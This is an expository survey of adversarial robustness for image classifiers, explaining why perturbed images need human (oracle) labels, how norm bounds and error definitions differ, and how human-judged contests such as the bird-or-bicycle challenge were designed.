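# Human Labels as Ground Truth for Adversarial Robustness: Why They Are Needed, What They Cost and How They Are Approximated

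## What an oracle label is and why robustness depends on it

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog", "container ship" or the digit 3. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier mislabel it. In the best-known cases, a person cannot tell the altered picture from the original, but the classifier switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Adversarial robustness means continuing to answer correctly under such alterations. Researchers have studied it intensively since 2013, when the term "adversarial example" first appeared, partly for security and partly because the failures show how differently machines and people sort images.

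To judge whether a classifier is wrong about a picture, we need a correct label to compare its answer with. For an ordinary test picture, this is the label in the dataset, which usually goes back to human judgement. An altered picture has no label of its own. Its correct label, called the oracle label, is whatever a person would call the picture as it now looks. Researchers rarely collect oracle labels. They usually reuse the original picture's label and keep alterations small enough that a person would presumably agree with it.

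### Perturbations, attacks and adversarial training

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel. The picture's original label is y, and the label the model returns is f(x). A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that is added to x to give the altered picture x* = x + δ. Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm, a rule that turns the list into one number, and the largest size an attack may use is the perturbation bound, ε. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so no colour value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255.

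An attack searches within that limit for the perturbation that most increases the model's loss, which measures its error on label y. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD starts at the image or at a random point nearby and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss grows fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back inside the limit if the step has left it, and repeats.

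Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ with a low average loss L(θ, x, y). Mądry and colleagues instead solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

so the model learns from pictures perturbed afresh at each step against its current state. The letter to watch is y. It does not depend on δ, so every picture within the bound goes into training with the label of the picture at the centre.

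Evaluation also uses the original labels. Robust accuracy is the share of test images to which the model still gives the original label under the strongest attack tried within the bound, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. To avoid this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, which is now a standard test. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two older attacks, one of which only queries the model's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them robust accuracy dropped by more than 10%. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list results for four strong classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at ε = 4/255.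 The best of them correctly classifies 79.7% of unperturbed images, 63.9% under a 100-step PGD attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

Those last two percentages count agreement with the original label. Croce and Hein count an attack as successful if the model no longer outputs the class of the original picture, and no step in their procedure checks what the perturbed picture looks like to a person. The procedure therefore relies entirely on the choice of ε to keep the true label unchanged. Mądry and colleagues want the allowed region to capture perceptual similarity, and they call for better notions of it. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, takes its bounds from the literature and relies on an assumption about human judgment, that within those bounds "the true label should stay the same". Reznik and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial training as providing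 robustness in a narrow sense, and treat agreement with human categories as a separate property.

### The human in the definition

The broad definition of an adversarial example mentions neither norms nor original labels. It covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model answer incorrectly, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write it as

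f(x*) ≠ O(x*),

where O is the oracle and O(x) is the label a human would assign to image x. Read literally, the formula has a person in it. Computing the left side takes a run of a program. Computing the right side takes somebody willing to look at the picture. Tramèr and colleagues remark that the definition has proved hard to work with for this very reason, and that the field has settled for a relaxed version with small perturbations.

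*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) added the oracle to the formal definition of an adversarial example. The formulas then in use required only that the perturbation be small and that the model's answer change. The paper added a third requirement, O(x) = O(x*), which means that the oracle must give the original and perturbed inputs the same label. It defines an oracle as a decision process that generates the true labels for a particular task. For image recognition, the oracle is often a group of human annotators. For malicious PDF files, it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and checks whether it does harm. Image recognition has no equivalent, because a program that could reliably tell whether a blurry picture still shows a frog would make training a classifier for that task unnecessary.

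Wang and colleagues also argued that the size of a perturbation should depend on how the oracle perceives the input. Someone reading a handwritten 0 ignores the background pixels, so a change there should count for little. They therefore split the oracle into a step that extracts features and a step that decides, and measure distance between the extracted features. If the oracle almost never changes its answer between two inputs that are close by this measure, the third requirement follows from closeness and can be dropped from the formula. They point out that most earlier work made this assumption without stating it. Their own framework assumes that the oracle is free of noise, and they leave the noisy case for later. This is an idealisation, because people disagree about pictures and a single-valued O(x) allows only one answer for each.

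In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used the oracle to sort perturbations into two kinds. A perturbation is "semantic" if it changes the oracle's answer and "nuisance" if it doesn't. A classifier should respond to semantic perturbations and ignore nuisance ones.

Tramèr and colleagues then added a label to the oracle's options. Their O maps an input to one of the classes or to ⊥, "cannot be labelled", which is for images that show no class at all, such as a scribble or a patch of static in a digit task. A standard classifier always outputs a class, so the formula f(x*) ≠ O(x*), taken literally, would count an error on every such image. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model to agree with the oracle only where the oracle assigns a class.

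### Four ways to count an error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that papers used different definitions of a successful attack, and that the difference lay in what each compares the model's answer on x* with. They distinguish three:

- Prediction change: f(x*) ≠ f(x). The model contradicts its own earlier answer, whether or not that answer was right.
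- Corrupted instance: f(x*) ≠ O(x). The model misses the true label of the original input, which the dataset supplies as y.
- Error region: f(x*) ≠ O(x*). The model is wrong about the perturbed input itself.

Only the error-region definition needs a label for the perturbed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists all three definitions as common but adopts the corrupted-instance one because labels for perturbed points are usually missing. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) notes that an attacker aiming for the error region should also have access to the oracle. Current papers still use different definitions. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), on a defence against attacks that see only a model's scores, defines adversarial examples by prediction change, while *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026)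 uses the original label.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) proposed a further rule in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, using a reference labeller g, which in vision tasks is the human visual system. A perturbation that turns an input x into x* counts as adversarial only if the model and g agree on x, g gives x* the same label as x, and the model does not. If the model was already wrong about x, that is an ordinary error. If the perturbation changes g's label, it does not count as a successful attack.

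### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are single numbers instead of pictures. People call a number positive when it is above 0, but the model has learned a slightly wrong threshold of −0.2. The test input is 0.3, which both classify as positive. With ε = 0.6, an attacker may move it anywhere between −0.3 and 0.9.

At x* = −0.25, both the model and people have switched to "negative", so the model is correct. At x* = −0.1, the model still predicts "positive" but people label the point "negative", so the model is wrong. The two points score as follows under each definition.

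| Definition | x* = −0.25 (model negative, people negative) | x* = −0.1 (model positive, people negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | error | no error |
| Corrupted instance | error | no error |
| Error region | no error | error |
| Suggala and colleagues | not counted | not counted |

The two definitions that don't need a new human label get both points backwards. If ε shrinks to 0.25, the attacker can reach only 0.05 to 0.55. People and the model both label that whole range positive, so there is no adversarial example under any of the four rules. If the model's threshold were 0.1, it would label 0.05 negative while people label it positive, and all four rules would count that as an error.

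The most awkward case is an intermediate radius such as ε = 0.4, which lets the attacker reach down to −0.1. The model never changes its answer, so a test against the original label finds no errors, although the model is wrong about every number between −0.1 and 0. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) makes this point in general. It calls the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the bound, and shows that the first risk can be zero while the second is positive. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) explains that the first version requires labels only for the test points, while the second requires the true label at every point of the ball.

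The opposite mistake is to count a perfect model as failing. If the model uses people's own threshold, 0, and ε is 0.6 again, it makes no errors. Yet under the corrupted-instance definition the input 0.3 still counts as a failure, because the correct answer at −0.25 is "negative". Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case, the parity functions, whose value depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the correct answer, so the true function, measured against itself, has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the worst possible score.

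### When the definitions coincide

According to Diochnos and colleagues, the prediction-change and error-region definitions give the same adversarial examples if the model labels the original input correctly and every input within the bound has the same true label as the original. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the second condition, which they call truth proximity, to agree with the error-region definition. For images, whether truth proximity holds at a particular ε depends on human vision, so only evidence about people can settle it.

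Without it, the gap can be large. Diochnos and colleagues calculated it for rules that answer "yes" exactly when every bit on some list is 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. If a learned rule checks 100 bits and the true rule checks only 5, their formulas imply that an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the prediction, but needs at most 6 flips to reach an input that the rule gets wrong. The learned rule therefore looks very robust when judged by prediction change. They recommend the error-region definition as the default and regard the other two as possible approximations when the true label of x* is unavailable. That seems right, because the original label is an estimate of the oracle label whose quality depends on ε.

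Several theoretical papers had concluded that accuracy and robustness conflict, so that no classifier can fully achieve both. Suggala and colleagues attribute this conflict to the usual definition of robustness. If two inputs within ε of each other have different true labels, an accurate classifier has to change its answer somewhere between them, and the usual definition penalises it for doing so. They also observe that people seem to be both accurate and robust.

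Their main theorem concerns the objective R(f) + λR_adv(f), where R is the ordinary error rate, R_adv is the share of inputs that an attacker can perturb adversarially under their rule, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight between them. The theorem assumes that the reference labeller is Bayes optimal, meaning that it always picks the most probable label and no classifier makes fewer errors on average. Every classifier that minimises the objective is then also Bayes optimal, whatever the value of λ. A model that copies the reference labeller has the lowest possible R. Its R_adv is zero, because the rule covers only perturbations that leave the reference labeller's answer unchanged, and these leave the copy's answer unchanged too. The copy therefore minimises both terms, so there is no trade-off between them.

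Without the requirement that the reference label stay the same, the result holds only if practically no input lies within ε of a point where the Bayes-optimal answer differs (a margin condition). Suggala and colleagues illustrate this using points with 30% label noise in two squares separated by a gap. For ε up to 1, half the width of the gap, training against the original labels reaches the best possible error of 30%. For larger ε, the error rises if λ is large enough. Suggala and colleagues leave open whether CIFAR-10 and similar benchmarks satisfy the margin condition at the usual values of ε.

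The theorem holds only if the reference labeller is Bayes-optimal. Suggala and colleagues defend this assumption on the ground that humans produce the labels in the first place. If the labeller is not Bayes-optimal, the trade-off returns, and λ determines whether the trained model ends up closer to the optimum or to the labeller. The theorem also does not make robust models easy to find. In one of the paper's constructions, a linear classifier comes within two percentage points of the best possible error rate and still has an adversarial risk of at least 95%.

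Most importantly, the rule cannot be applied without knowing g(x*), so human labels are still needed, now to limit what the attacker may do. Later proposals have the same requirement. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) notes that a large fixed radius reduces accuracy wherever the regions around differently labelled points overlap, and defines the most robust classifier that loses no accuracy. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a model to keep its prediction constant only as far out as a Bayes-optimal predictor would, and notes that the resulting loss cannot simply be estimated from a data sample. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) applies the reference labeller to graphs, adds a penalty for being "over-robust", and proves a matching result on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

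### Sensitivity, invariance and the two sets of images

A model can disagree with people in two ways after an input is changed. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the change alters the model's answer but not the human's. This is the classic case, and standard attacks look for it. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the human's answer changes while the model's stays the same. The point −0.1 on the line is invariance-based. The point −0.25 is neither, because the model and people changed their answers together, though a test against the original label counts it as a failure.

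Jacobsen and colleagues introduced invariance-based adversarial examples, with no limit on the size of the change. They produced images with entirely different content that an ImageNet classifier gave the same scores on all 1,000 classes. They also observed that the same picture can be either kind of adversarial example, depending on the image the attacker started from. A picture of a dog that the model calls a cat is a sensitivity failure if the attacker started from a dog that the model recognised, and an invariance failure if the attacker started from a cat. Tramèr and colleagues restored the limit on the size of the change, because the attack is trivial without it. An attacker who wants to replace an 8 with another digit without changing the model's answer only has to find a different digit that the model already mistakes for an 8. They also require the new picture to have a label, which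 excludes ⊥. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) continues work on the unbounded version. It studies large perturbations that leave the model's answer unchanged, and reports that nobody has yet used the established methods for measuring human responses in this setting.

Both failures can arise from a norm that does not match human perception. On the line, the point at 0.3 keeps its human label however far it moves right, but its label changes if it moves left by 0.3. A single radius is therefore too small in one direction and too large in the other. Tramèr and colleagues show that the same problem occurs with images under any distance that does not match the oracle. If ε is smaller than the smallest class-changing perturbation, the model may still be fooled by larger changes that leave the human label the same. If ε is larger, training teaches the model to ignore a change that alters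 the label. Their experiments on handwritten digits support this, and they prove that a distance that fully matches human labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

Whether an example is sensitivity-based or invariance-based depends on the model under attack. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduces terms that depend only on the image and the bound. An image x* within the bound around x is oracle-invariant if it keeps the oracle label, O(x*) = O(x), and oracle-sensitive if its oracle label is different. In the line example with ε = 0.6, the numbers above 0 are oracle-invariant and those from −0.3 to 0 are oracle-sensitive. With ε = 0.25, there are no oracle-sensitive points. For Addepalli and colleagues, an ideal model keeps its answer on oracle-invariant images and switches to the new oracle label on oracle-sensitive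 ones. They set no requirement for images without an oracle label.

Benchmarks score an attacked image by its original label even when the attack has changed the image so much that people no longer see the original class in it. Such an image is not a valid test item. A model that correctly predicts the new class is marked wrong, while a model that still predicts the original class is marked right.

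## The case for keeping the original label within a small radius

Reusing the original label within a small radius is an approximation, but it has lasted because it solves several practical problems. Methods that return to human labeling lose some of those advantages.

### What the convention makes possible

The plainest advantage is cost. However many perturbed images adversarial training makes, it needs no labels beyond those already in the dataset.

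Keeping the original label also lets attacks run without human supervision. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 75 implementations of defences against adversarial examples. An AI agent receives a defence's description and code and has to write a program that produces images to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues chose this task partly because a machine can check the result by computing the defended model's accuracy on the perturbed images. If success meant disagreeing with the oracle label, a panel of people would have to label the perturbed images from every attempt.

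Fixed labels also let laboratories compare results. *RobustBench* fixes the dataset, the bound and the attack, and reruns the evaluation of each submitted model. It excludes models that tend to make standard attacks fail without being more robust, such as those that add randomness to their outputs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, relies on such shared rules. It follows an existing protocol at 8/255 and retrains none of the rival methods. It compares its robust accuracy of 50.45% with the published figure for the strongest earlier fast method, which is 0.46 points lower. A gap that small is meaningful only if both laboratories count errors in the same way, and two panels of human labellers might well differ by more than that.

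Mathematical certificates depend on the convention most of all. When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, so robust accuracy measured by attacks is only an upper limit. A certificate is a proof that, for a given test image x with label y,

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If every image within the radius keeps the original label y, robustness at an image x means that the network outputs y for every allowed x + δ. Nobody could inspect all these images, but because y is constant, the statement concerns only a program and a region of numbers and can be proved like any other theorem. It would contain an unknown function of human vision if y were replaced by O(x + δ), the label a human would give the perturbed image. The share of test images for which the statement is proved is a lower limit on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues justify adversarial training in a similar way,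 arguing that if the loss is small for all allowed perturbations, no allowed attack can fool the network.

Research on norm-bounded robustness may also have benefits beyond security. The RobustBench website justifies this research by its uses in transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task), in interpreting what networks have learned, and in handling kinds of perturbation not seen in training.

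### Where the usual bounds came from

Two of the standard values appear in the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. They trained and tested at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with grey values from 0 to 1, and at 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. They give no reason for either number in the main text. Both bounds use the same norm, but the first is 30% of the full range and the second is about 3%.

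Mądry and colleagues point out that letting an attacker change each pixel by more than 0.5 is absurd, because the attacker could then turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label. A smaller bound can still let an attacker change what people see. Tramèr and colleagues made digits within a bound of 0.3 that most viewers read as a different digit. Under that bound, a black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7, so white strokes stay brighter than the black background, but the edges of a stroke are already grey, which helped the attack.

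The ImageNet value took longer to settle. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) still used 16/255 as its baseline, following another group's protocol. *RobustBench* then fixed 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It took these values from earlier papers, along with the assumption that labels stay the same within them. The bounds are therefore conventions open to dispute, and their authority comes mostly from repeated use.

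### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench as of July 2026. The leading models in the four categories were all versions of MeanSparse, a method published in 2024.

| Dataset and bound | Models listed | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unperturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
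| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy in 2017 under a 20-step PGD attack. The top RobustBench entry in March 2021 reached 66.58% under AutoAttack, and the record later rose by almost nine points. The newest model that Bunzel found on the list dates from 2024, so progress may have stalled or researchers may have stopped submitting. Sources also disagree about which model is first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different one at the top. RobustBench publishes both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score under any known attack, and ranking by the second could explain the difference.

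Robust models still make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than conventionally trained networks do. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their accuracy on these pictures is 7.59 points lower on average than that of conventionally trained networks with the same or a similar design, according to Bunzel.

The remaining 25 points on CIFAR-10 measure the distance to a perfect model only if the original labels still apply to the perturbed images. The leaderboard score cannot separate real failures from images that no longer show their original class.

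### Why a misaligned distance leaves errors at any radius

The formal objection, due to Tramèr and colleagues, begins with what an ideal distance would do. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image with the same oracle label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. In symbols, whenever O(x) = O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

A distance that breaks this rule anywhere is misaligned, and the usual norms break it easily. One of the paper's illustrations replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of size 19 in the ℓ2 norm. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible.

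They also define the smallest class-changing perturbation of an image,

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ },

which is the distance from x to the nearest image that people would put in another class. Images that show no class at all don't count.

For example, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, so ε*(x) for this 3 is at most 20 when distance is measured by the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm). Sliding the original 3 sideways by a couple of pixels changes many more than 20 pixels, but the digit is still a 3. By this measure, the shifted 3 is further from the original than the 5 is.

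Suppose a model learns to give the same answer for every image within 10 pixels of the original 3. It may still misread the shifted 3, because the training objective covers nothing beyond 10 pixels. This would be a sensitivity-based error. If the bound is instead 25 pixels, the 5 lies inside it, and a model that keeps its answer everywhere within the bound must call the 5 a 3, which is an invariance-based error.

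In the general case, let x₂ be the closest image to x from another class, at distance ε*(x). If the distance is misaligned around x, some image x₁ of the original class is at least as far from x as x₂ is. Every choice of ε then has one of two problems. If ε is below ε*(x), robustness within the bound does not protect x₁, and if ε is ε*(x) or larger, it guarantees a mistake on x₂.

A large radius is the more serious problem, though, because it forces the model to make an error, while a small radius only leaves room for one that a good model may avoid for other reasons. The argument is a reason to prefer small bounds, even though Tramèr and colleagues present it as a criticism of norm-bounded robustness in general.

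Certified models are the clearest case of the error forced by keeping the original label. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. They perturbed 100 digits within this bound to try to change the human label, with partial success. The classifier still gave the original label for 96% of these digits, and it agreed with human viewers on 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had edited by hand, it agreed with human viewers on 12%. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it only covers agreement with the original label, even where a perturbation has changed the human label.

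### Why nobody can simply pick a better distance

The obvious remedy is to replace the norm with a distance that follows human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 that a fully aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because each can be used to construct the other.

An aligned distance and one labelled example of each of the ten digits would be enough to classify every picture of a digit correctly, without any training. Each new picture gets the label of the nearest example. If the new picture is a 7, only the example 7 shares its oracle label, so by the definition of alignment that example is the nearest. The same reasoning applies to the other digits.

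Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned because pictures of the same class are always closer than pictures of different classes.

Anyone who could supply the distance would therefore also have the classifier, and would not need robustness research. But the lemma concerns perfect alignment over all possible images. It doesn't rule out an imperfect distance that is much better than ℓ∞.

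It also does not show that the small-radius convention fails, because the convention requires only that ε be below ε*(x) for the images in use, which is a weaker condition than alignment. Even a crude norm can meet this condition if the bound is small enough. Checking the condition is difficult because ε*(x) is defined in terms of the oracle. If people give a perturbed image a different label, the size of the perturbation is an upper limit on ε*(x), as with the 20-pixel change to the 3. But a failed search for such an image does not establish a lower limit, since a more skilful editor might have found a smaller change.

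### Is small-ball robustness at least necessary?

*RobustBench* concedes part of the objection by calling robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". The claim of necessity is hard to dispute within a radius where people's labels stay the same, because a model that changes its answer there is wrong about a picture that people can still read. Once ε exceeds ε*(x), keeping the same answer is no longer necessary and is sometimes a mistake. This defence therefore depends on the assumption it is meant to support, that people's labels stay the same within ε.

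There is also evidence that training a model to be robust within a small radius can make it agree less often with human labels on inputs outside that radius. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST models at a range of bounds and tested them on digits that people had relabelled after perturbations of 0.3 or 0.4. Models trained at larger bounds agreed with people less often, and even those trained at bounds below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network did.

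A model adversarially trained at a bound of 0.2 kept the original label on only 6% of images under a PGD attack at 0.3, yet at that distance it was already more likely than an undefended model to miss real changes of digit. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images brought the models closer to human judgement, but those trained at large bounds still matched it less well than the undefended model did.

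These results come from one dataset of simple digits, with far larger bounds than anyone uses on photographs. Still, they are evidence against the idea that robustness within a small radius is a harmless first step that later work can build on.

### Does a smaller bound restore the assumption?

In principle, if ε is smaller than the lowest ε*(x) in the dataset, every perturbed image keeps its class, so the perturbation never makes the original label wrong. A smaller ε also improves accuracy on unperturbed images. In *SORA* (2026), which tests a fast training method on CIFAR-10, this accuracy is 87.85% at ε = 4/255, 79.90% at 8/255 and 67.66% at 16/255.

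One drawback is that the most fragile image sets the bound for all the others. A blurred bird that nearly looks like a deer would force a tiny bound on a sharp photograph of a lorry. Robustness also tends not to extend far beyond the bound used in training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that a network trained at 8/255 specialises in attacks of that size, and that its robustness does not carry over consistently to other sizes. A laboratory that lowers its bound to protect the labels therefore gives up protection against larger changes that people would also ignore.

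Ordinary training results would also not show that a bound is too large. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a model can fit the data even when some training labels are wrong, as long as no two training images of different classes lie within ε of each other, and tidy datasets leave a lot of empty space between classes.

In one artificial example, the first number of each input determines the true class, being +1/2 for one class and −1/2 for the other. The second number is +1 or −1. In general it has almost nothing to do with the class, but in the cleaned-up dataset it nearly always matches. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on this dataset, and no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer, so its robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is close to perfect. But changing the first number by slightly more than 1/2 reverses the true class, so an attacker can make this classifier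 wrong on every input. MNIST has features of this kind. The number of bright pixels is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but within MNIST it is a fairly good one, and it remains useful under perturbations of 0.4.

### A separate radius for each image

A single bound can be too large for some images and too small for others, so Balaji and colleagues proposed in 2019 that each image have its own. They argued that robustness at a radius of 8/255 is impossible for some CIFAR-10 images, and gave the example of a bird that has pictures of deer within that distance. Ideally, they write, each radius εᵢ would be as large as possible without including an image of another class.

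Nobody knows that radius in advance, so the procedure adjusts it during training. After about ten passes with the same radius for every image, it attacks each image at a radius slightly larger than its last one. If the model still gives the original label, the radius grows. If not, the procedure repeats the attack at the old radius, and reduces the radius only if the model gets the label wrong again. It then averages the new radius with the previous one to avoid sudden jumps. If the model misclassifies an image even without any perturbation, the procedure trains on the unperturbed image.

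This recovered much of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 83.20% to 87.26%, while its accuracy under a 1,000-step attack at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. On ImageNet, where the comparison model had been trained at 16/255, a ResNet-50's accuracy on unperturbed images rose by almost 12 points. Its accuracy also rose under attacks at 4/255 and 8/255, but fell from 35.82% to 22.72% at 16/255.

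The method has a basic flaw as an answer to the objection about labels, because it adjusts the radius according to the model's prediction. When an attack on a picture of a bird succeeds, the procedure shrinks the radius. It should do so if the perturbed bird now looks like a deer. But if the picture still looks like a bird, the model has misclassified it and needs more training at that radius. When an attack fails, the procedure increases the radius, even if the picture has come to look like a deer and the model makes an invariance-based error by still classifying it as a bird.

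Balaji and colleagues report that images with small radii often look ambiguous and visibly change class at a perturbation of 16/255, while those with large radii do not. This is encouraging, but they judged a sample of images themselves and did not use a panel of viewers. They also evaluated the models at uniform bounds against the original labels, so the new radii changed only the training.

Later versions used different signals to set the radius, but none came from people. *CAT* (2020) raises each image's radius until the classifier gets the perturbed image wrong, up to a cap. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses the model's margin, the probability it gives the correct label minus the highest probability it gives any other. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the direction of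 each perturbation, roughly whether it moves along the surface on which natural images lie or away from it. It gives half the images the full bound and the other half zero, which avoids computing a second attack.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still attributes the trade-off mainly to images that the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. These may overlap with the images that people find ambiguous, but a model can also have low confidence on an image that anyone would recognise. Setting a radius just below ε*(x) therefore requires a person to look at the perturbed images.

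## The case for asking people, and how it is done

If an error is an output that differs from the judgement of the people a model is meant to match, only those people can confirm that an error has occurred. When perturbations are kept small, researchers can skip asking them and presume that they would still give the original label. Researchers can't presume this when an attacker repaints a picture or submits an entirely new one, because the original label may no longer apply or may never have existed.

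Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that real attackers mostly have this freedom. They adopt the broad definition of an adversarial example and complain that most papers on defences study a toy game unrelated to any specific security concern. They distinguish five sets of rules by what the attacker may submit:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives a picture and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
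- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker may make any change, as long as the picture clearly shows the same content, for instance the same person.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything with a certain kind of content, such as any picture of a cat.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything.

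The first three rules refer to a human observer. So does the fourth, except in cases such as malware, where the program must still function. An ε-bound is meant to approximate only the first rule.

One of their examples is someone who illegally streams a boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. Such people crop the picture or re-film a television screen. Their viewers, who have not paid the subscription fee, tolerate these obvious changes as long as they can still enjoy the fight. No norm describes which changes this attacker may make, but a person can easily tell whether the match is still watchable.

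Even when an attack on an image classifier is unconstrained, somebody has to decide whether the model's answer was wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) reached a similar view from experiments on handwritten digits. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, they call for human studies wherever the true label becomes ambiguous and no algorithm can infer it.

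People make mistakes too. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that camouflage and disguises deceive human judges, and that small perturbations can fool people with little time to look. A single hurried answer is therefore a poor substitute for the oracle label. Anyone who treats human answers as ground truth has to decide who judges, how long they may look and what to do when they disagree.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

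*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out such rules for a public contest with prize money. Defenders would submit image classifiers, and attackers would try to break them with any picture they liked. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that human labelling makes this freedom possible.

The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people reliably agree on and that ordinary machine learning already performs perfectly on ordinary test images, but that nobody could solve with a hand-written program. Judges could also answer "ambiguous / not obvious", so an attacker could not win with a picture that had no clear answer.

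At least three judges would look at each submitted picture and say whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, choosing among "definitely yes", "definitely no" and two unsure answers in between. To answer "definitely", a judge also had to be confident that no other judge would say the opposite. A picture would count only if every judge was definite that one class was present and the other absent. The bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and had to be real, not a toy or a painting.

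A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It lost if it made even one confident mistake, defined as naming one class when all the judges had named the other. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. A model could abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures.

Attackers would have full access to each model, including its code and trained parameters. Because people would have to check every attack, each team could submit at most ten a day. At the end of each week, the organisers would publish the new attacks and send them to the judges. A defender who found a supposedly clear picture ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which would either consult more judges or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal only in exceptional cases, since they could usually upload a similar picture instead.

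Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers or the team itself offered a prize for breaking it. Before paying out, the board would re-examine every attack on that defence and confirm that the judges had rejected pictures correctly. This check matters because the judges must be unanimous for a picture to count, so one careless judge can hide a genuine break.

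The rules favour the defender because an attack fails if even one judge is unsure, and a model can abstain on anything that looks unusual. Brown and colleagues accept this because they wanted a model that never makes a confident mistake. But a model could have won by recognising ordinary photographs and abstaining on everything else, which is a much weaker achievement than agreeing with people about difficult pictures.

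### What became of the contest

The full contest appears never to have started. The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: one within an ℓ∞ bound, one within an ℓ2 bound and one that rotated and shifted the images. Nobody had to judge these images, because the changes were limited and the original labels could be kept.

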